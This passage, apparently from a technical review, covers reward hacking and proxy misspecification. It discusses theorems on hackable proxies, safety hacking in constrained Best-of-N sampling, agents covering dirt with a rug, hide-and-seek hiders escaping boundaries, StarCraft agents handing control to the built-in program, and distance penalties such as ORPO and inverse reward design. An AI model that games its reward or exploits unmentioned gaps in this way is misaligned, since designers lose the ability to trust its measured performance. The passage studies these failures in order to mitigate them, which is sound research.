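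Wang and Huang (2026) reach a milder version of the same result in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. Their agent divides a fixed amount of effort between the qualities of a task, and its behaviour depends partly on the evaluation and partly on what the designer wants. Suppose speed and care are equally valuable, each yields the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation measures only speed. The best split is half and half. The agent puts 80% of its effort into speed if the evaluation accounts for half of its motivation, and 99% if it accounts for 90%.

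Wang and Huang argue that the problem gets worse as agents gain tools, because pairs of tools can interact badly. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and 100 tools make 4,950. They prove that evaluation covers a vanishing share of what matters unless its budget grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools. But they assume that each interaction needs its own check. A single check on the outcome, such as whether anyone got hurt, could cover many interactions.

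### When a proxy can be hacked at all

A proxy is a stand-in for the designer's true objective. For example, reward minus a penalty from a faulty cost function is a proxy for the same score with the right costs. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order to the true objective. If no such pair exists, improving the proxy score can never make the true score worse.

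In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that omits only the kitchen is unhackable if the robot only chooses which rooms to clean. Cleaning one more rewarded room always makes up for leaving the kitchen dirty, so the proxy never ranks a worse result higher. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. So an omission is harmless when everything the proxy leaves out matters no more, in total, than any one thing it includes.

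This case is no longer safe once the robot can act randomly. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, half the time, while another cleans the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen every time. The proxy that omits the kitchen ranks the first robot higher, 0.5 to 0.4, although its true value is lower, 0.5 to 1.4.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the agent may use any stochastic policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two is constant. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state and action. If two objectives use essentially different weights, some small change in the visits raises one value and lowers the other. Restricting the agent to policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or nearly deterministic, doesn't avoid the problem.

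With a finite list of policies, Skalse and colleagues find that useful unhackable proxies exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the small correction that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always do, and a proxy that distinguishes two policies either ranks them correctly or reverses them. The paper extends the theory to agents that have the right reward but a faulty model of the world. On large sets of policies, such a model almost always ranks some pair in the wrong order, and a finite list no longer guarantees a safe exception. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which any such reversal stays below a chosen size.

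These results are less serious than they sound, because a proxy counts as hackable even if the two policies differ only trivially or training would never find them. Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) likewise treats the lack of a formal definition that captures realistic cases as a basic obstacle to preventing reward hacking. The theorem also assumes that values are weighted sums of visits, which a transport penalty isn't. But a risk distribution can still reverse the order of two policies, as it did in the warehouse with the forklift lane, even with a correct target.

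Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, point out that most known examples of reward hacking are benign, and that it is unclear whether the catastrophic scenarios in earlier work, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, are easy to avoid. They give conditions under which catastrophe is hard to avoid. In their model, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies more information than is practical. Simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives good results. The argument assumes that optimising an arbitrary objective is far worse than acting with no information. This is plausible for an agent that can reshape the world, but less so for one that can only move dirt around a floor.

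### Safety hacking

The theorems on omission do not establish how likely a particular system is to select something unsafe. Wachi and colleagues calculate this in their 2026 paper on safety hacking, for a common way of using language models called constrained Best-of-N sampling. A program draws N answers to a prompt and discards those that a learned safety model rejects. It then returns the remaining answer with the highest score from a learned reward model, or nothing if no answer passes.

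Safety hacking occurs when the returned answer passes the learned test but is unsafe. It happens in two stages. In the first, contamination, the safety model lets some unsafe answers through. In the second, amplification, the reward model ranks one of those answers above all the safe ones.

Choose any reward score t. Let a be the probability that a single answer is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let u be the same probability for an unsafe answer. The chance of safety hacking is at least

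(1 − a)ᴺ − (1 − a − u)ᴺ,

which is the chance that at least one unsafe answer scores above t and no safe one does. It is at most

1 − (1 − u)ᴺ + (1 − a − u)ᴺ,

because an unsafe answer can't win if a safe one scores above t and no unsafe one does.

Suppose 1% of answers are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe answer can. Setting t at the highest possible safe score gives a = 0 and u = 0.01, so the lower bound is 1 − 0.99ᴺ. The program returns an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time with 100 samples and 99% of the time with 500. Now suppose that 5% of answers are safe and score above some high threshold, while only 0.01% are unsafe and score above it. With 100 samples, the upper bound on the probability of returning an unsafe answer is then 1.6%.

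The outcome therefore depends on which kind of answer is more common at the very top of the reward scale. Wachi and colleagues prove that safety hacking becomes certain as N grows if there is a rising threshold for which Na, the expected number of safe answers above it, shrinks to zero while Nu, the expected number of unsafe ones, grows without limit. This can happen if the reward model's errors follow bell curves and the curve is wider for unsafe answers, no matter how rare those answers are.

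In a simulation of this, 39% of answers were safe and accepted, 1% were unsafe but accepted, and 60% were rejected. The true value was 0.8 for safe answers and 0.2 for unsafe ones, but the reward model's errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe answers and 1.0 for unsafe ones. Among the runs that returned an answer, the rate of safety hacking rose from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192, and the average true value fell from 0.79 to 0.20. When the errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 for both kinds of answer, the rate fell to zero by 32 samples. So extra sampling is dangerous only when the unsafe answers that pass the filter have an advantage in the ranking.

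### Why a small average error isn't enough

Suppose a model gives only two answers, one safe and one unsafe. The unsafe answer appears once in 10,000 samples, and the safety model scores it 0.95, just enough to pass. The reward model overrates the unsafe answer by 0.1 and is otherwise correct. The root-mean-square errors are small, about 0.0095 for the safety model and 0.001 for the reward model. But with 30,000 samples, the program returns the unsafe answer 95% of the time.

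The average hides the problem because it weights each error by how often the model produces that answer. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring sample, so an unsafe answer with even a tiny score advantage is chosen if it appears once, however rare it is. In general, about 3 divided by the unsafe answer's frequency is enough samples for a 95% chance of choosing it.

Wachi and colleagues therefore limit how strongly the program can concentrate on a few answers. Let p(y) be the probability of an answer y among those that pass the filter, and π(y) the probability that the program returns it. Their measure of concentration is

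C = Σ π(y)²/p(y).

If the program picks a passing answer at random, C is 1. If it always returns an answer that makes up 1% of the passing ones, C is 100. Let κ be the unsafe share of the answers that pass. The probability of returning an unsafe answer then differs from κ by at most

√((C − 1) κ (1 − κ)),

however many samples the program draws.

Constrained pessimistic sampling chooses randomly among passing answers, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. It clips extreme rewards and uses a parameter β to limit the concentration. In the simulation, κ was 2.5%, and β = 1 guaranteed a C of at most 5. The bound then allows a rate of up to 34%, but the observed rate never exceeded 2.4%. With β = 0.02, which permits much more concentration, the observed rate reached 15% at 8,192 samples.

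The bound limits how much the ranking can amplify contamination, but it doesn't reduce the share of unsafe answers that pass the filter. If 10% of the answers that pass are unsafe, a program that picks among them at random returns an unsafe one 10% of the time. Average accuracy does matter for contamination, because a smaller error in the safety model puts a lower ceiling on κ. The designer needs a better filter to reduce contamination, and a limit on concentration or a better reward model to keep the ranking from making it worse.

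### Tests with a language model

Wachi and colleagues tested this on 714 prompts from three collections of harmful requests. For each prompt, they drew 256 answers from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, filtered them with a safety model, and ranked the rest with a reward model. They used a separate classifier, from HarmBench, to determine which answers were actually unsafe. The table gives the rate of safety hacking among cases where the program returned an answer. The last two columns split the rate at 256 samples by cause, and their sum may differ slightly from the total because of rounding.

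| Safety model and reward model | 1 sample | 256 samples | No safe answer passed | Unsafe answer outranked safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard and Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard and Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma and Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

With Beaver, the helpfulness model from Safe RLHF, more sampling made the system less safe, almost entirely because of how it ranked the answers. When Skywork ranked the same answers, more sampling made the system safer. The results may differ because the most helpful answer to a harmful request is often the harmful one. Keeping reward and safety separate has advantages, but it can leave the safety model as the only defence.

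Pessimistic sampling kept the rate closer to that of picking at random with Beaver, but with Skywork it did worse than taking the top answer, at 8.7% against 6.8%. Skywork's ranking favoured safe answers, and pessimistic sampling gave up some of that benefit. A designer who doesn't know which kind of reward model they have might still accept that loss to guard against one like Beaver.

The effects were modest compared with those in the simulation. Drawing 256 times as many answers raised the rate by about half with Llama Guard and Beaver. The increase with ShieldGemma was smaller and could partly be noise, since the standard errors of the two rates were 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points. The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, so some of the answers it labeled unsafe may have been harmless.

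The theory covers only answers that the program draws independently and ranks once. In reinforcement learning, each update changes what the agent tries next, so training could steer the agent towards the safety model's mistakes, which independent draws find only by chance. Wachi and colleagues suspect that this feedback would amplify errors more than a single ranking does, but they don't show it.

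### Dirt under the rug

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, deliberately built a task with a gap between the measured score and the true one, then measured the effect of adding a constraint. A robot moves on a 5 × 5 grid with four dirty squares and a bin. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, so both actions raise its reading. The true score counts only dirt that reaches the bin.

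Osei first wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. One always covered the dirt and the other always tried to deliver it. Their average sensor readings were nearly the same, at 24.0 and 23.9, but their true scores were 0 and 3.6.

Osei then trained one agent on the sensor reading alone. A second agent also lost 2 points each time it covered dirt, and 2 points if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended.

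| | Sensor only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor reading | 23 | 23 |
| Dirt delivered (of 4) | 0 | 2 |
| Times it covered dirt | 2 | 0 |

The second agent stopped hiding dirt, but the penalty may not be the only reason. That agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. An agent with the demonstrations but no penalty would have shown how much each contributed. Both agents trained on a single layout. Osei describes the second agent as free of abandonment, but its reported cost of 1, with no covering, means it ended the episode with one unit of dirt undelivered.

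Osei also proves an exact relationship for this grid:

gain in sensor reading = dirt delivered + penalised events.

The robot can remove dirt from the sensor's view only by delivering it, covering it, or picking it up without delivering it. So if a designer strictly limits the penalised events to K, the dirt delivered is at least the sensor gain minus K. Osei reports that the relationship held for both trained agents, but the figures aren't quite consistent. Both agents started from the same layout and finished with a reading of 23, yet their reported gains are 2 and 3.

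The relationship shows why the penalty could work well. The sensor gain minus one point per penalised event equals the amount of dirt delivered, leaving aside discounting and some extra guidance rewards. Osei stresses that the agent never receives the true score, but the sensor and the penalty together contain it. A designer who can list every way of fooling the sensor has, in effect, written the true objective. If the robot could also push dirt behind a cupboard, and nobody had thought of that, the relationship would fail and the agent could exploit the gap.

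### Limits that nobody wrote down

In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from the researchers who saw it. They distinguish flawed rewards from environments with missing constraints, though they admit the boundary is fuzzy.

In early versions of a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the missing constraint was a boundary around the playground. The hiders, who had a head start, learned to grab a wall and run away backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. Rewarding them for staying hidden was reasonable, but nobody had specified that the game should stay in one place. The researchers added boundaries and a penalty for leaving the area. Later, the hiders learned to exploit the way the simulator handled contact to push ramps out through the new boundary walls, so that the seekers couldn't use the ramps.

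Another case comes from small battles in the video game StarCraft II, where researchers wanted agents to learn to fight as a team. Rewards rose during training, but the agents had learned to run out of the area where they had control, at which point the game's built-in program took over and fought for them. The researchers found this only when they watched the agents play, and they fixed it by changing what happened at the boundary.

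In both cases, a human player would have respected the limit that the designer left out. Dharna and colleagues chose these cases for being surprising, so the cases show that exploitation happens, but not how often.

None of these agents had a risk distribution, which might offer some protection that a cost function lacks. A robot whose cost function omits the stairs can stay at the top of them indefinitely without penalty. If a risk distribution instead treats all three squares as equally safe, staying at the top has a transport cost of 1.67, because the target puts only a third of the robot's time there. With a large enough λ, that would limit how much time the robot spends at the top. But matching the target still means spending a third of its time there, and one visit may be enough for a fall.

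Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and there is no evidence yet on how often deployed agents would exploit gaps in a risk distribution. A first step would be to put a new hazard on the shortest route through Shahrooei and Baheri's grid, leave it out of both the distribution and the reward, and count how often the agent crosses it as λ rises.

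## Does staying close to known behaviour protect against gaps?

A designer who can't list every danger may know of behaviour that has worked out acceptably, such as ordinary human driving or how an older robot operated in the same building. Training can keep a new policy close to that behaviour, which is called the reference policy. The target distribution then comes from the states the reference policy visits, so nobody has to give each state a safety value.

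Staying close to known behaviour can protect against dangers that nobody has noticed. Suppose an older cleaning robot worked in a building for years without going near an open shaft that nobody had listed as dangerous. Its record includes no visits to the shaft, so a policy that stays close enough to that record will also stay out of the shaft.

### Proxies that work for ordinary behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan) develops this idea. It defines a reward function as a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere, the two rewards can differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

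In one traffic simulation, self-driving cars merge onto a highway among human drivers. The true reward is higher when commutes are short, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. With ordinary drivers, the two are correlated. But a policy trained on speed alone stops a car on the on-ramp forever, so nobody merges. Highway traffic flows quickly, but the cars stuck on the ramp never arrive. People hardly ever drive like this, so the correlation measured on their driving gave no information about what happens when a car does.

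### A lower bound on true reward

Let J(π) and J̃(π) be the average true and proxy rewards over a policy's discounted visits, and let π₀ be the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

[J(π) − J(π₀)] / σ ≥ (1/r) { [J̃(π) − J̃(π₀)] / σ̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²) }.

The left side is the gain in true reward, which the designer can't see. It is measured in units of σ, the standard deviation of the true reward across the reference policy's visits. The first term in the braces is the gain in proxy reward, in units of its own standard deviation σ̃. The last term is the most that the proxy's errors could account for. It grows as the correlation weakens and as the new policy's visits move away from the old ones. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures that movement:

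χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ₀(s, a) − 1,

where μ and μ₀ are the occupancy measures of the new policy and the reference policy.

Suppose r is 0.8 and a policy gains one standard deviation of proxy reward. If χ² is 1, the true reward must have risen by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4 for the same gain, the bound is −0.25, so the policy could be worse than the reference.

The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If a quantity has variance v across the reference policy's visits, a shift of size χ² can change its average by at most √(vχ²). (The concentration limit for safety hacking works the same way, since C − 1 is a chi-squared divergence.)

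The bound suggests maximising

J̃(π) − λ√χ², with λ = σ̃√(1 − r²).

The penalty weight λ ranges from zero for a perfect proxy to nearly σ̃ for a very weak one. The penalty is zero for the reference policy, so the policy that maximises this objective has at least as high a true reward as the reference, but it may not have a higher one. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any r between 0 and 1, there are problems where some policy would improve both rewards, but the lower bound on true-reward improvement isn't above zero for any policy.

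### Why they compare visits instead of actions

Developers of language models already penalise distance from a reference policy, but they usually measure it by comparing action probabilities. Small changes in those probabilities can have large consequences over time. Suppose a robot works in a hallway next to stairs that it can fall down but can't climb. At each step, the reference policy goes over the edge with probability 0.0001, and a new policy does so with probability 0.01. The two policies act almost identically in the hallway, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their actions averages only about 0.018. But with γ = 0.99, the share of discounted time at the bottom of the stairs rises from 1% to 50%, and the KL divergence between the policies' state visits is about 1.6.

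Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation of diabetes patients. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference at each step left glucose levels far outside the healthy range. They also studied a broad family of penalties based on action probabilities, including KL, and proved that none of them can guarantee that a policy with a better penalised score also has a better true reward.

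For a language model that gives one answer to one prompt, the two comparisons are equivalent because the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. They generally aren't equivalent when a model acts over many turns or uses tools.

The choice of chi-squared over KL matters even for single answers. If the new policy makes an answer 1,000 times as likely as before, the KL penalty each time the answer appears is the logarithm of that ratio, about 6.9, while the chi-squared penalty is about 1,000. A high score from the reward model is therefore much less likely to outweigh the penalty for strange text.

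### What an unseen state costs

Different measures of the distance between distributions give the most different results when the new policy visits a state that the reference policy didn't. Suppose the new policy divides its time between three neighbouring cells in the proportions (0.5, 0.49, 0.01). The table compares it with reference policies that spend half their time in the first cell, little or no time in the third, and the rest in the second.

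| Reference's share of the third cell | Transport cost (plain distance) | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.036 | 0.98 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.010 | 0.082 | 100 |
| 0 | 0.010 | Infinite | Infinite |

Transport cost depends very little on whether the reference policy has ever visited the third cell. Entering an unmarked shaft next to a busy route therefore adds almost nothing to the transport cost. A designer could raise the ground cost of that step, but only after learning about the shaft.

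If the reference policy never visited the third cell, the KL and chi-squared penalties are infinite for any new policy that does. (KL taken in the other direction, from the reference to the new policy, would be only 0.01.) This is reasonable caution, because the reference policy's record contains no evidence about that cell. But the penalty would also be infinite if the cell were a new ramp that let the robot avoid the stairs.

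In practice, the prohibition is weaker. Laidlaw and colleagues use occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), which trains a classifier to distinguish the new policy's visits from the reference policy's and uses the result to estimate μ/μ₀ for each state and action. The agent then loses reward in proportion to this estimate.

The classifier's estimates are finite, and Laidlaw and colleagues also cap the penalty to keep training stable. In their pandemic simulation the cap is 0.1 per step, so a policy could gain by entering an unseen state if the proxy reward there exceeded 0.1. They report that making the cap ten times larger or smaller had little effect on the results.

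In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) reran ORPO and found that its policies visited states and actions the reference policy never reached. These made up about 0.04% of visits in a traffic environment and 0.025% in a tomato-watering gridworld. The true reward there could be arbitrarily bad, so even these small shares remove the guarantee. Training the classifier more thoroughly cut the share by half in traffic and by almost 90% in the gridworld, but lowered the true reward in both.

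### Results in five simulations

Laidlaw and colleagues tested several penalties in five settings. Besides traffic and glucose, they used a pandemic simulation where the agent sets lockdown rules and the proxy leaves out the political downsides. In the language model setting, a reward model with 70 million parameters served as the proxy for one with 8 billion. In the tomato gridworld, the proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, which makes every tomato look watered to the robot.

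The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands. Higher is better.

| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
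| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every agent did much worse than the reference policy without a penalty, but better than it with a chi-squared penalty on visits. In the traffic and glucose tasks, this penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward, but in the pandemic task it achieved only 11%. Good pandemic policies may be too far from anything the reference policy does.

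The language model's improvement was also small. With the chi-squared penalty, another model preferred its answers to the reference policy's 52.8% of the time, compared with 51.5% with the KL penalty. But chi-squared was more reliable. Its worst run won 52.0% of its comparisons, while one of the five KL runs won only 11.9%.

The tomato result is less impressive than it looks. The reference policy was trained on the true reward and then given a 10% chance of taking a random action at each step, so the agent mostly had to learn to stop taking random actions. A designer who already had such a good reference policy would have little need for the method.

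### Choosing the weight without seeing the true reward

These results use the best λ for each setting, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose by looking at the true reward. A designer who could do that wouldn't need a proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses the true reward to choose the divergence for its version of this method, to give the method its best possible performance. The published scores therefore show that good choices exist, but not that a designer could find them without the true reward.

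Choosing the wrong λ can greatly lower the true reward. In traffic, reducing λ to a quarter of its best value lowered the true reward from −1.15 to −54.35, nearly as bad as having no penalty. The mistake wouldn't be visible in the proxy reward, because a hacking policy also scores high on it.

The formula λ = σ̃√(1 − r²) is supposed to solve this problem. In traffic, glucose and the tomato gridworld, the best λ was a fifth of σ̃, which the formula recommends only if r is about 0.98. The most cautious value it allows is σ̃. In theory, the best policy under that penalty can't be worse than the reference policy, whatever r is. But in glucose, the policies trained with it scored −113.3, compared with −72.6 for the reference. Either training didn't find the best policy, or the classifier estimated the penalty badly.

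Liu and colleagues had worse results with the formula. In the tomato gridworld, they calculated λ for values of r from 0.1 to 0.9, and ORPO scored between 0.1 and 0.8, compared with 5.96 for the reference policy and 9.10 for ORPO with a tuned λ. Laidlaw and colleagues report scores of about 8 or more for λ in much the same range. The difference suggests that a safe weight in one implementation may not be safe in another, though neither paper explains it. In the pandemic simulation, Liu and colleagues' ORPO policy scored −12.84, below the reference policy's −12.01, so it counts as reward hacking by the definition above.

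Liu and colleagues acknowledge that neither ORPO nor their own method has a principled way to choose the correlation r when it is unknown. They suggest, among other options, estimating r from the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's visits. This could fail for rare hazards, which are the ones a designer is most likely to miss.

In the earlier example, the proxy omits a cost of 100 in a state that the old policy visits 0.1% of the time and the new one 30%. If the proxy is otherwise exactly right, has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to the hazard, the true correlation r is 0.30 and the formula gives a λ of 0.95. The new policy would then incur a penalty of about 9, which should be enough to rule it out. But a sample of 1,000 visits can easily miss the hazard. If it does, the two rewards match perfectly in the sample, so the estimated r is 1 and the formula gives a penalty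 of zero.

### Four gridworlds where a good weight may not exist

Tuning the weight can't help if no weight gives the right answer. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested for this by training three policies in each of four gridworlds. "Frozen", the reference policy, learned in a version of the environment where hacking was impossible and then stopped learning. "Hacking" learned from the faulty reward, and "Oracle" learned from the true reward.

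They then looked for a λ that would rank Oracle above both Frozen and Hacking when each is scored by the faulty reward minus λ times its distance from Frozen. Suppose the faulty reward gives Frozen 5, Oracle 8 and Hacking 20, and the distances from Frozen are 2 for Oracle and 4 for Hacking. Oracle beats Frozen only if λ is below 1.5, and it beats Hacking only if λ is above 6, so no λ works. If Hacking's distance were 12, any λ between 1.2 and 1.5 would work.

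The distances would often be infinite for policies that never act randomly, so Opryshko and colleagues added randomness in two ways. "Soft" policies choose each action with a probability based on its estimated value, and "5% random" policies take the best action but occasionally choose one at random. The table shows the percentage of 10 training seeds for which some λ worked.

| Policies and distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
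|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, root chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random, root chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In nine of the 16 combinations, no seed had a suitable weight λ. Even where many seeds had one, a single λ might not have worked for all of them. Every attempt failed in Rocks and Diamonds, where a switch makes each rock appear to be worth 10 points per step instead of −1, while a diamond is worth 1. A λ large enough to cancel that much false reward would probably also cancel the gain from collecting diamonds.

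### Do the two studies conflict?

Both studies include a tomato gridworld, and their results there seem to contradict each other. The choice of reference policy may explain the difference. Laidlaw and colleagues used the intended policy plus some random moves, so their reference was close to the intended policy. Opryshko and colleagues' Frozen policy was trained in a different version of the environment, and such policies transfer imperfectly to the full one. A distance penalty works best when the intended policy is close to the reference and the hack is far from it.

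The studies also used different tests. Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents with the penalty and checked whether they did better than the reference policy. Opryshko and colleagues ranked three finished policies and required the one trained on the true reward to come first. A weight could fail this ranking test and still lead to a modest improvement, since training can find policies other than these three. It could also pass and still lead to a new hack that none of the three policies used.

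The ranking test is also sensitive to how the researchers add randomness. Replacing the soft policies lowers the success rate with chi-squared from 100% to 40% in Absent Supervisor and raises it from 0% to 60% in Box Moving, so the exact percentages don't mean much. But the basic problem is real, and Laidlaw and colleagues' own proof that the bound can't always rise above zero supports this. Their experiments show that staying close can work with a well-chosen reference policy and weight, but not that a suitable weight exists for every acceptable reference.

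Opryshko and colleagues instead have the agent discard a new experience if learning from it would lead to a worse policy by the agent's current estimates. This method performed about as well as Oracle in all four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, without a reference policy. But the agent first needs data that contains no hacking. For the gridworlds, getting that data meant building a version without the loophole, which a designer can do only after finding it.

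### Vouching for a policy

A designer who uses a reference policy has to vouch for that policy instead of for each state, and a policy is easier to check. For example, if the old robot made about 30,000 independent trips without a fall, the designer could claim with 95% confidence that it falls less than once in 10,000 trips.

The new policy can also keep the old one's faults. Suppose the reference is the warehouse robot that wanders between the two safe ends and spends 1/11 of its time in the forklift lane. The chi-squared divergence is 1.2 for parking at a safe end and 10 for parking in the lane, so it ranks the two correctly, unlike transport with squared distance. But wandering has a divergence of zero, so the penalty discourages the robot from becoming safer than the reference.

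A good record can also become outdated. If somebody removes the gate at the top of the stairs, the old robot's visits there no longer show that the spot is safe. The penalty stays the same unless the state description includes the gate.

Replacing the reference policy with the current policy from time to time would allow more new behaviour. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) calculates that for language models, k stages of training with penalty weight β should lead to the same optimal policy as one stage with weight β/k. In its experiments, however, the version with replacements earned a significantly higher true reward, which the paper attributes to the path training takes. But each new reference policy is unvetted unless someone tests it.

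People can also disagree about which behaviour is acceptable. Laidlaw and colleagues built their pandemic reference partly from strategies that governments used against COVID-19. Someone who thinks those governments closed schools for too long, or reopened too early, would have a reason to reject that reference.

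## Can the agent treat the specification as uncertain?

A designer writes a reward or a risk assignment with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent treat what the designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wants, and that it trust this evidence mainly in the situations the designer considered. When the agent meets something new, it should become less sure of its instructions, and it can avoid the new thing or ask about it.

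In their example, an engineer expects a robot to drive over dirt paths and grass. She rewards it for reaching a target and penalises grass. The robot then comes to lava, which she never thought about and did not penalise. A robot that takes the reward literally drives straight into it. But the maps she had in mind contained no lava, so she could have written the same reward whether lava was harmless or disastrous, and the missing penalty is no evidence that lava is safe.

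### Inferring what the designer meant

The method assumes that the true reward for a route is a weighted sum w·φ. The vector φ counts the route's features, such as steps, grass squares and lava squares, and the weights w give the value of each. The designer writes weights w̃ for a training environment. A robot that follows them there produces some average feature counts, φ̃. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in training:

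P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃).

The number β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that w is what the designer really wanted,

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w),

where P(w) is the prior, the robot's belief before it sees the written reward. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ̃) over every reward the designer could have written.

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one with six steps on dirt and the other with four steps, two of them on grass. Each step subtracts 1 from a route's value, and the robot initially assigns equal probability to grass being bad, which subtracts another 3 per grass square, and to grass subtracting nothing extra. The dirt route is worth −6 either way, while the grass route is worth −10 if grass is bad and −4 if it isn't. The designer writes a reward that sends the robot along the dirt. If the only alternative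 was a reward that sends it over the grass, then with β = 1 the designer had a 98% chance of choosing the dirt reward if grass is bad and a 12% chance if it isn't. The robot should now be 89% sure that grass is bad, or 99.8% sure if β = 3.

Neither route crosses lava, so the lava count is zero whatever the designer writes. The lava weight therefore has no effect on the calculation, and the robot's belief about lava remains the same as its prior.

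The inference is very different if the hazard was present during training. Suppose the training map had a short cut over lava that gains 3, and the designer's reward sent the robot across it. Crossing is worth 3 if lava is harmless and −7 if lava carries a penalty of 10, compared with 0 for going round. A robot that initially considered both equally likely would now put the chance that lava is harmful at about 0.1%, because a competent designer would be very unlikely to write that reward if lava were harmful. But if designers overlook an open shaft in the building where they train the robot, this method can make the robot more confident that the shaft is safe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of designers' errors is simple and doesn't cover systematic mistakes.

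Z(w) is hard to compute, because each reward the designer might have written requires solving a new planning problem. One approximation uses a random sample of these rewards. Another treats the written reward as β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces in training, and infers the true reward from them.

### Doubt doesn't make an agent cautious

Now suppose the shortcut earns a reward of 3 but crosses unknown terrain, which brings a penalty of 10 with probability p and no penalty otherwise. Crossing has an expected value of 3 − 10p, and going round has a value of 0.

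| Probability of harm, p | Expected value of crossing | Expected-value agent | Worst-case agent | Expected value if it can ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2 | Goes round | Goes round | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0 | Indifferent | Goes round | 2.1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | Crosses | Goes round | 2.4 |
| 0.01 | 2.9 | Crosses | Goes round | 2.97 |

An agent that maximises expected reward behaves like one that is certain the terrain carries a penalty of 10p. It crosses whenever p is below 0.3, however unsure it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the agent risk-averse. It draws a set of possible weights from the posterior and chooses the route with the highest worst-case score across them.

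The "worst case" is only the worst of the samples drawn. If each sample has probability p = 0.2 of being harmful, ten samples include a harmful one 89% of the time. With p = 0.01, even 100 samples include one only 63% of the time. Choosing the number of samples therefore also sets the agent's risk tolerance.

Worst-case planning also depends on the zero point of each reward function. Suppose one route scores 5 and 1 under two possible rewards, and another scores 3 and 2. The second route has the better worst case. Adding 10 to every score under the second reward doesn't change which route scores higher under that reward, but the first route now scores 5 and 11 and the second scores 3 and 12, so the first has the better worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points for setting the zero. Measuring rewards against the average features seen in training worked best,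 which they attribute to the similarity between their training and test maps.

In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) also tried subtracting the variance of the possible rewards from their average. At p = 0.2 the variance is 16, so crossing scores 1 − 16 = −15, and the agent crosses only if p is below about 0.03. Liampas warns that an agent with a large variance penalty might do something harmful just because its result is certain. In this case, if the only other route had a known net value of −7, the agent would take it, even though −7 is the worst that could happen on the unknown terrain.

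### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method on simulated maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured how often the robot entered lava.

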